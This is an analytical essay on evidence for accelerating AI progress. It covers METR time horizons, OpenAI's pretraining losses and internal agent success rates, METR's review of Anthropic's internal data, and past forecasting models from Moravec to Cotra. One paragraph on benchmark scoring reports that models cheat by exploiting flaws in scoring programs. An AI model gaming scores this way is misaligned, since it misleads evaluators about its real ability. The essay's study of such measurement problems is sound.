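The small number of long tasks is a more technical problem. *How to game the METR plot*, which criticises the original suite, counts only 14 tasks in the length range that determined the leading models' scores at the time. Most were cybersecurity puzzles or exercises in training machine-learning models, which AI companies practise anyway. Solving one or two more of the 14 would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

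METR responded to the shortage by increasing the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, one fewer than in the old suite, and used estimated times for the rest.

Errors in these estimated times probably don't create the trend. If METR's times for long tasks were twice the true ones, the newest horizons would be at most one doubling too long. The trend since 2024 covers about eight doublings, so removing one would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to about 100. Large errors in the newest scores would matter much more for detecting a change within the past year.

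Models can also raise their scores by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the program that scores a task. METR has removed or rewritten tasks that made this easy. Counting a cheating run as a success overstates the model's ability, but counting it as a failure may understate what the model could have done honestly. Metavert describes the reverse problem, also found by METR, in which agents lost credit for aiming at a score that the instructions had told them to reach. With only five tasks of 16 hours or more, a different decision about one of them changes the success rate in that range by 20 percentage points. A few such decisions hardly affect a trend across a dozen models, but if newer models cheat more often than older ones, the way cheating is counted would change the trend's slope.

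The ECI's main weakness is that its points have no natural unit. One way to give them meaning is to convert them into human working time. Naam reports that, among the models METR has measured, about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year means a doubling every 130 days, and a gain of 6 points a year means a doubling every ten months.

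The conversion makes the ECI's straight line look like exponential growth in task length, with a doubling time close to METR's figure since 2023. But the two measures cover many of the same models and much of the same subject matter, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Recent ECI scores are also imprecise. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equivalent to more than five months of progress.

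### Real tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer, but work inside a company often has neither. In September 2026, OpenAI published the first monthly data on how often its agents succeeded at tasks its researchers had given them, grouped by how long each task would have taken a person. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out the uncertain ones. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

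Ramez Naam, a technology writer, saw no sign of runaway progress in those first figures. In November he compared an updated set from OpenAI, and a similar chart from Google DeepMind, with the horizons implied by the models' ECI scores. He estimated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The ECI scores imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, so the gap is widening.

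Naam raised the OpenAI figure to make some allowance for problems that weren't the model's fault: some requests were ambiguous or impossible, and some of the agents' tools didn't work. He doesn't accuse METR of claiming that benchmark horizons carry over directly to real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that performance drops when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

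The difference in length between the benchmark and real-work horizons is easier to explain than the difference in their growth. METR's task times come from generally skilled people who are new to the task, while an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would reduce Naam's gaps to factors of about 3.3 and 4.1. At one doubling every four months, real work would then be seven or eight months behind the benchmark. A constant gap would not explain the difference in growth, because both horizons would then grow at the same rate.

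The best answer to Naam on growth is that his result depends on the 80% threshold. OpenAI reports that between March and October, agents' success rate without help doubled on two-to-four-hour tasks and rose even faster on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Fitting METR's type of curve to these success rates gives a rough time horizon for each month, with the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale used as the task length.

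| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours | 2.6x |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 1.3x |

The 50% horizon in this calculation doubles every five months, not far from METR's trend, while the 80% horizon, calculated from the same four success rates, takes about a year and a half to double. Agents improved most on long tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. A flatter curve lowers the 80% horizon, as METR says it can in its note on the method.

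The 80% figures are especially uncertain because the calculation extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, so their closeness to Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck. His estimate may use better data on short tasks. Still, the October data support the claim that agents are quickly becoming able to do long tasks some of the time but are becoming reliable much more slowly. They don't support the broader claim that AI is improving slowly at real work in general.

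Changes in what researchers ask agents to do could distort the trend in either direction. OpenAI found that its researchers gave agents longer and higher-level work as the year went on. If the tasks within each length range also became harder, the success rates understate the improvement. Researchers may also have learned which jobs agents do well and stopped handing over the others, in which case the rates would overstate it. Success varied widely with the kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

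Naam's preference for the 80% threshold makes sense when mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot. An agent that succeeds half the time may be good enough for a researcher who can test the result in a minute, but it may save no time for one who has to reread every line. According to METR's note, converting a time horizon into a research speedup requires knowing how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the agent's work. METR suggests measuring those times with screen recordings or logs from programming tools.

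## Training-loss records and assessments from inside the laboratories

Benchmarks can show that AI is improving faster, but they are poor evidence of why. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public scores can't show how much AI speeds up its own development, and that measuring this takes direct evidence from inside the companies. Some of that evidence came out in November 2026, when OpenAI published its pretraining losses and METR reported on internal data at Anthropic. Both companies seem to have made much faster progress in 2026 than before, though perhaps for different reasons.

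### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has long judged its base models by their loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and less than 0.8 for its recent models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, cited some of the values in between when he replied to OpenAI in December.

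If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model with loss L typically gives the correct next token a probability of e⁻ᴸ. The last column of the table shows this probability.

| Model | Date | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
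| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 2026 | 0.76 | 47% |

The loss hardly moved for almost three years after GPT-4 and then dropped. Two days after OpenAI released the figures, METR fitted two straight lines to them. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. At the faster rate, the loss falls by 0.12 in nine months. That is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and the model with a loss of 0.76, so the published values are consistent with METR's steeper line.

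The factor of seven depends a good deal on GPT-4.5, an unusually large model. Zvi notes that GPT-5.5, released more than a year later, scored about the same. Part of the improvement after February 2026 therefore only returned OpenAI's current models to a level GPT-4.5 had already reached. If we count only record losses, the rate was about 0.017 a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 and at least 0.067 a year between GPT-4.5 and November 2026, which is nearly four times as fast rather than seven.

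The recent large drop in loss isn't the first. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than four months after ChatGPT. A line through those two points is steeper than METR's line for 2026, although using release dates exaggerates the pace because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 well before releasing it.

### What could explain the drop

OpenAI attributes the drop mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. This is plausible because GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, even though training runs across the industry kept growing and pretraining methods kept improving in the years between them. If OpenAI had built up better pretraining methods and more compute without using them in a new base model, it could have released several years of progress at once. The loss fell by an average of 0.04 a year from GPT-4 to the model with a loss of 0.76.

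If stored-up gains explain the faster fall in loss, the fall should slow once they run out. Pachocki expects further new abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. At METR's faster rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in five or six months. If it keeps falling at that rate through 2027, stored-up gains will be a poor explanation. A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because loss also falls more slowly as it approaches its floor.

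Larger models could also account for much of the drop, since a larger model trained on enough text has a lower loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the models around it mainly because of its size. A chart of loss against training compute could separate better methods from bigger training runs, but OpenAI's chart shows loss over time. Zvi quotes a METR staff member who thinks gains in compute efficiency, rather than the amount of compute, are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research, but the loss figures alone don't show this.

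Another possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer and GPT-4o a newer one with about twice the vocabulary, and OpenAI's figures may not correct for the change. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text equally well. If the new tokens covered 5% more code on average, the loss would rise by about 0.045, which is more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. An uncorrected change would therefore have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the flat period look flatter. The tokenizer could explain the drop in 2026 only if OpenAI switched again, to one with shorter tokens.

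The choice of test text is more worrying. If OpenAI trained its newer models on a larger share of code, their loss on code would fall faster than their loss on ordinary prose. If the snapshot is recent, it might also use software libraries that didn't exist when OpenAI trained GPT-4, which would favour newer models. OpenAI accepts that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what it trained them on. Measuring loss on several kinds of text would show whether the 2026 drop is general.

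The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the whole curve is a measurement artefact. Zvi doubts this but thinks it possible, and reports that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out text. OpenAI tests every model on the same text, so an unusually hard passage raises all the losses together, which makes the small sample less of a problem. Leaks would be a bigger problem, because if copies of a few test files were in the newer models' training data, those models could reproduce parts of the test text.

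AI help probably explains little of the break. OpenAI credits automation with only a smaller part of the acceleration, although it says AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. The timing supports that judgement, because developers choose a model's design months before they release it. An improvement in February 2026 therefore came from decisions made in 2025, when AI agents were much less capable. Pachocki expects the larger effect to come later, and thinks AI could produce an avalanche of pretraining discoveries as soon as 2027, as OpenAI's models recently did in mathematics.

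### Why an unknown floor makes slopes hard to read

Even a perfect model couldn't predict everything a programmer will type next, so the loss has a floor above zero, and OpenAI doesn't know how high it is. As in the small training experiments, the gap between the loss and this floor follows a power law, so the same drop in loss represents more progress when the floor is close. The table shows how much effective compute would have to grow to produce OpenAI's figures, for three assumed floors. It uses an exponent of 0.1, close to the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small Transformers.

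| Assumed floor | Gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | Gain from GPT-4.5 to the model at 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5x | 4x |
| 0.4 | 2.0x | 16x |
| 0.6 | 3.2x | 230x |

Both periods last just under two years, and the gain after GPT-4.5 is larger under every assumption. On a logarithmic scale, it is 3.7 times the earlier gain with a floor of zero and 4.7 times with a floor of 0.6. A floor flattens a loss curve, so it can't create a sudden drop, and straight lines fitted to loss probably understate how much progress sped up.

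Depending on the loss floor one assumes, the same two losses could mean a fourfold or a 230-fold increase in effective compute. These figures are only illustrations, since Gundlach and colleagues measured their exponent on different text, and a fitted exponent changes with the assumed floor. But they show why METR's 0.156 a year is not a rate of progress in the way a doubling time is.

### Anthropic's reply and the gap between loss and ability

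Kaplan objects to relying on loss mainly because reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its loss. He compared the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

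From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by 0.002 and the benchmark score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The speedup in benchmark scores around 2024 was therefore almost undetectable in loss, and a sevenfold speedup in loss doesn't necessarily mean a sevenfold speedup in ability.

Epoch AI's public index showed no matching break up to June 2026, although OpenAI's lowest-loss models came later. Pretraining may have replaced reinforcement learning as a source of gains just as reinforcement learning was becoming harder to scale. In that case, the overall pace could stay the same even as pretraining sped up sharply.

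Kaplan also published a loss curve for successive Claude models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, a flat period much like OpenAI's, even though their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Those models came out in 2024 and early 2025, too early to show whether Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster in 2026.

Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations each, and many with far less, according to figures from Kaplan reported by IT之家. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in the summer of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Scale alone therefore can't explain how capable Anthropic's released models have become. Better methods, better data and more effective reinforcement learning are likelier causes. Anthropic's unreleased models may be larger.

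### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their report on 5 November. They could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each area, headcount, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive in a few cases, but no outside group had published an assessment based on comparable information.

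METR's overall judgement, as quoted by Zvi, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Part of the evidence is a 1.9-fold increase in the growth rate of AECI scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty in the fit, while METR's wider range presumably also allows for doubts about an index of easily checked tasks.

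Other estimates for Anthropic are a little lower. The system card Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a factor of 1.7. METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae. On Epoch AI's index, progress in Anthropic's released models sped up by a factor of about 1.6.

Including the unreleased models brings the estimate up to date but makes it sensitive to how METR dated them. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. A company's internal models are normally a few months ahead of its products. If METR dated the older models by their release and the newest ones by the end of training, the recent trend would look faster than it was. With a three-month gap between training and release, 15 months of progress would appear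 to take 12, a factor of 1.25 with no acceleration. This couldn't explain the whole result, because released models alone give 1.6 to 1.7, but it could explain the difference between 1.7 and 1.9.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Kaplan's later disclosure that most 2026 Claude models are modest in size supports this view. OpenAI, by contrast, names compute as one of the two main causes of the fall in its own pretraining loss, but METR was explaining a rise in benchmark scores, which also reflects reinforcement learning. METR also ruled out only faster growth in training compute, so compute may have kept growing at its old rate and contributed as much as before.

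### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR's best guess is that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it stresses that the figure is very uncertain. Taken literally, this means that if the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, it would have reached 1.2 without the extra AI help. AI therefore made development about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which is less than a doubling. The same calculation gives a factor of 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.1 at the high end.

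METR also thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. This is hard to reconcile with a single faster rate from October 2025 onwards. Either the other causes faded as AI's contribution grew, or the pace kept rising during the year, in which case the factor of 1.9 is an average and the current pace should be higher. A year of imprecise scores isn't enough to determine which happened, and the two possibilities have very different implications for 2027.

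The companies have several measures of their own, which differ mainly because they measure different stages between a person's work and a better model.

| Measure at Anthropic | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per contributor per day | Second quarter of 2026, against 2021–2024 | 8x |
| Median staff estimate of their own output | March 2026 | 4x |
| Average staff estimate in informal polls | October 2026 | 12x |
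| Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | August 2026 | 26% |
| Growth of AECI scores | Since October 2025, against the earlier rate | 1.9x |

Anthropic says the eightfold figure for code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, according to The Decoder. Kwa (2026), an analysis by a METR researcher that others at METR dispute, argues that the figure is still informative. Kwa finds that if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output.

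How much additional code raises a researcher's output depends on the share of the job that is coding and on the quality of the code. In a simple model, output is the amount of code raised to the power s, multiplied by the amount of other work raised to the power 1 − s, where s is the share of the job that is coding. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by 8ˢ, which is 2x if coding is a third of the job and 2.8x if it is half. But if each line now accomplishes only half as much, the effective increase in code is fourfold, and a researcher who spends a third of the time coding gains 1.6x. Anthropic found that Claude's code was somewhat worse than its staff's in late 2025, so it isn't safe to assume that quality stayed the same.

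Staff estimates are weaker evidence. The March figure of 4x comes from a survey of 130 employees about Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic thinks the real number is a bit lower. In the October polls on Slack, people who used the most capable internal model thought it made them 12 times as productive, about double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gave these polls very little weight because respondents put little effort into their answers. In May, it had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, citing its sample size, the wording and coarseness of its questions, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions (METR, 2026).

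Even if the 12x were right, the company wouldn't develop models 12 times as fast. Suppose that AI speeds up a share f of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall speedup is then

1 / ((1 − f) + f/12)

An overall speedup of 2 requires f to be about 55%. If AI then did its 55% instantly, the overall speedup would rise only from 2 to 2.2. Most of any further acceleration would have to come from extending AI to the remaining work, roughly 45%, which matters much more than whether staff are 12 or 20 times as productive at the work AI already speeds up.

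Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tries to measure how far AI has spread through the company's AI R&D work. It rates each kind of work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely on its own. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the AL4 share was below 1% in February 2026, and that by August AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. Anthropic had not reached AL5 in any area.

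This index grew far faster than any measure of progress, and the two are not interchangeable. If Claude did 26% of the work in no time and people did the rest at their old speed, development would be 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be larger, since AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if people spend much of the saved time on supervision. Anthropic also warns about using AI systems to evaluate work that AI has done. The index is most useful for tracking how quickly the division of labour is changing. METR's interviews suggest that for now most of the speedup comes from AI assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

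### Anthropic's own conclusion and the redacted evidence

In September 2026, two months before METR's report, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. This finding and METR's could both be true, because METR compares the total pace of improvement with the past, whatever the cause, while Anthropic asked whether AI in particular had caused a lasting doubling. On METR's central figures, AI had made development about 1.7 times as fast even in October, which is still less than double. Anthropic's finding doesn't rule out a smaller speedup, and Zvi recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, estimated one of at least 1.5x.

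Some real disagreement remains. METR read both the public and private versions of the risk report Anthropic published in August, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, that the company has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR also had later data, because Anthropic finished training the newest model in September or October. Someone who applied the same test in September and November could reasonably have reached different answers.

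Outsiders can do little to settle the question. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR remained free to publish its overall conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable for details of training methods, but it is less convincing as a reason to withhold total figures, given that OpenAI published its losses the same month and Anthropic published its own in December.

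The redactions make some of METR's conclusions harder to check than others. Anyone can confirm that the scores of released Claude models have been rising faster, but not the extra acceleration that comes from unreleased ones. Outsiders can't use public scores to check the 80% share, or METR's statement that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. METR itself is not confident about the bottlenecks, because its view of them changed several times as it received more detailed information. Its researchers and Anthropic's are also unsure how to fit the evidence together, so seeing all of it might not have produced agreement.

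METR's assessment is somewhat more credible because METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it access and free use of their models. Zvi adds that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they read one into ambiguous data. However, METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

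## Forecasting models built on these curves and their record

Forecasters have used computing trends to predict human-level AI since the 1970s, so some of their predictions are now old enough to check. Early models extended only the falling price of hardware. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra added spending and algorithmic efficiency, and newer models also account for AI speeding up its own development. Forecasters have mostly done well when they continued a well-measured trend, but much worse when they guessed rates that nobody had measured properly or predicted when a trend would change.

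### Moravec and the price of a brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec wanted to know when a computer as powerful as a human brain would become affordable. He started from the retina, because engineers had written vision programs that did a similar job. Moravec (1998) sets out the estimate in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*:

1. The retina detects edges or motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
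2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 trillion instructions a second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of that power, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain to chess. The check is weak because Moravec had no independent way to measure that share.

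His forecasts changed a good deal over the years, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004).

| Forecast made | Operations per second for a brain | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked microprocessors, built with an effort like the Apollo programme | In about ten years |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, built with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
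| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

Between the last two forecasts, Moravec raised the target a hundredfold, to ten times the speed at a tenth of the price, but the predicted date hardly changed. He explained that computing costs had begun to fall faster. A hundredfold error in the target also shifts the date by only about seven doubling times, or seven years at the pace he saw in the late 1990s.

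Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. xAI's Colossus cost about $7 billion and performs 2.0 × 10²⁰ operations a second, so $1,000 bought about 30 trillion operations a second in 2025. If price-performance keeps growing by 49% a year, $1,000 will buy 100 trillion in 2028. This comparison somewhat overstates his accuracy, because these are 16-bit operations on chips built for AI, and he was counting general-purpose instructions.

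He was less successful in suggesting that progress might keep accelerating. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s, and he wrote that his chart suggested even shorter doubling times. But the price-performance of AI chips has recently doubled every 1.7 years.

Moravec's method also doesn't predict when the software will exist. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that in 1988 he predicted human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he predicted it for 2040, so by 1999 he seems to have allowed about ten years between cheap hardware and human-level machines.

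### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected computing to keep speeding up. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that each method of computing improves exponentially until it exhausts its potential, which gives it an S-shaped curve, and that engineers then move to another. He counted five methods so far: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He thought the combined curve bends upwards because each stage provides better tools for building the next and because success attracts more money.

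To show the bend, he plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought on 49 famous machines. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He called this "double" exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

Kurzweil applied the same idea to technical progress in general, whose rate he thought was doubling every decade. At that pace, a century would bring about 15,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, but he estimated about 20,000 because he expected the acceleration to increase too. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, gives his best-known predictions, which are that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029 and that by 2045 people will have merged with it and multiplied their intelligence a billionfold.

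The main objection is that a joined curve depends on which milestones its author chooses. Kurzweil's general history runs from the first cells through the Cambrian explosion and early humans to the World Wide Web, with ever shorter gaps between milestones. But people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. Suppose important inventions had arrived at a steady rate, and a historian listed five from the past ten years, five from the 90 years before that, and five from the 900 years before that. The gaps would shrink about tenfold from one group to the next, so progress would seem to accelerate sharply toward the present, whatever year the historian was writing in.

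The computing chart is much better evidence, because speed and price are measurable. Nordhaus and others have also found faster-than-exponential improvement in computers over long periods. Selection can still exaggerate the bend. Moravec noticed on a similar chart of his own that 1990s machines differed less in value for money than earlier ones, probably because competition drove out the bad ones. That would have moved the average machine closer to the best and steepened the fitted curve, even if the best machines had improved no faster than before.

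Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that another technology would then speed up progress. Computing has since fallen behind his curve. From 2016 to 2025, the performance per dollar of Nvidia's AI chips rose 37-fold. It would have risen 512-fold if it had doubled every year, the rate he gave for 2001, and he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking.

No successor to the silicon transistor has taken over either. In 1998 Moravec listed quantum dots, single-molecule switches and quantum computers as contenders. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* grades a similar hardware forecast from 2021 and finds transistor density below its trend and AI chips far ahead of expectations. Its author had thought memory would keep improving partly because there were so many candidate technologies, and concludes that having ten candidates helps less than it seems to. Novel devices usually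 fail, and companies find a more ordinary way to continue. A defender of Kurzweil could call the specialised AI chip a sixth paradigm, but the law doesn't predict much if people can decide afterwards what counts as a paradigm.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil compared computers with a brain that had already learned what it knows. Cotra, who is now at METR, asked how much compute it would take to train such a system. Her 2020 model has three steps:

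1. Estimate the compute needed to train a transformative AI model with the methods of 2020.
2. Forecast how quickly hardware gets cheaper, developers spend more, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed.
3. Find the year in which a developer could afford the training run.

Nobody knew the answer to the first step, so Cotra used several guesses from biology. One was based on the computation in a human brain, another on all the computation in animals' brains over the course of evolution. She spread her probability across these guesses and, according to Epoch AI, reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the combined estimate spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Her median date was about 2050.

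*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, reviews Cotra's other assumptions using a 2025 comparison by John Crox. It also covers Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her model. Both forecasts came close on the fall in hardware prices. They also came close on the growth of spending, and so foresaw most of the data-centre boom. Neither allowed for longer training runs, which added about 1.5x a year. By far the largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to grow 1.3x a year, while Epoch AI estimates 3.0x.

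Together, their assumptions meant that effective compute would grow 3.6x a year, but on Epoch AI's figures it grew 10.7x. The retrospective puts human-level AI about 12 orders of magnitude away in 2020, so the table uses a simplified calculation to show how each error affects the time effective compute takes to grow a trillionfold.

| Correction to the assumptions | Growth per year | Time to grow a trillionfold |
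|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6x | 22 years |
| Physical compute only | 4.7x | 18 years |
| Algorithmic efficiency only | 8.3x | 13 years |
| Both | 10.7x | 12 years |

Correcting algorithmic efficiency alone removes nearly all of the delay. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's more detailed model, the model's median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra based her figure mainly on Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, equivalent to halving every 2.6 years, because researchers can't optimise directly for a transformative model that nobody has trained. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

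Later experiments make Cotra's assumption look better. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 20-fold gain in a decade for a small, fixed budget, which is 1.35x a year, almost exactly what she assumed. But the faster growth came from methods that help more as training runs get larger, and Cotra was forecasting very large runs. Whitfill argues that the true rate could be much slower than the 3.0x treated here as correct, so the size of her error isn't settled, though nearly every recent estimate is above 1.3x.

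Critics at the time paid more attention to the anchors. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the anchors were weak evidence about AI and that a new paradigm would make the calculation irrelevant. At growth of 10.7x a year, though, a 100-fold error in the compute needed moves the date by only two years, but the full range of 20 orders of magnitude corresponds to about 19 years.

A wider range for algorithmic progress would have improved the model. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised it for using single values for such inputs instead of distributions, which made it overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. The corrected model's forecast is close to today's typical forecast, but that doesn't show whether either is right.

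### When AI does the research

In Cotra's model, algorithmic efficiency improves at a rate set in advance. If AI does the research, the rate depends on how good AI already is. A simple version of this feedback starts with an experience curve in which research takes the place of production:

efficiency = (cumulative research)ʳ

The exponent r is the return to research. If r is 1, doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When models become twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research a year. Putting the two together gives the growth equation:

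growth rate of efficiency = k × efficiency^(1 − 1/r)

Here k sets the initial pace. As efficiency improves, the growth rate stays constant if r is 1, falls if r is below 1, and rises if r is above 1. Each doubling of cumulative research takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Return to research (r) | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together | Outcome |
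|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 3.5 years | 20 years | Progress keeps slowing |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | Exponential growth |
| 1.25 | 10.1 months | 2.5 months | 5.2 years | Growth without limit within 6.3 years |

In the last row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 6.3 years. This is hyperbolic growth. It is faster than Kurzweil's double exponential, which stays finite at every date. Real algorithms can't become infinitely efficient, so the equation would stop applying at some point. The three cases are hard to tell apart early on because the second doubling takes between 10 and 14 months in all of them.

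This result depends on the feedback. A fixed staff of human researchers adds the same amount of research every year, so each doubling of the total takes twice as long as the last. For efficiency to keep growing exponentially, the staff has to grow exponentially too, much as it did at the chipmakers.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself today

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so economists have to estimate how much better models actually help. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive this condition for an acceleration that needs no extra staff or compute:

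return to research × gain in research effort from more capable AI × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability in ECI points. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points. To keep the loop going, those seven points must roughly triple research effort, so each point must increase it by about 15%.

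Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain in productivity is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly found any gain in engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration by itself but is getting stronger.

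The 9% is probably too high for the period it covers, because staff tend to overestimate their gains and human labour is only one input to research. The calculation also pairs a survey about Claude Mythos Preview with the score of a different model. But the 15% threshold is just as uncertain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so the measured 9% would be enough. If efficiency doubles each year, the threshold rises to 24%.

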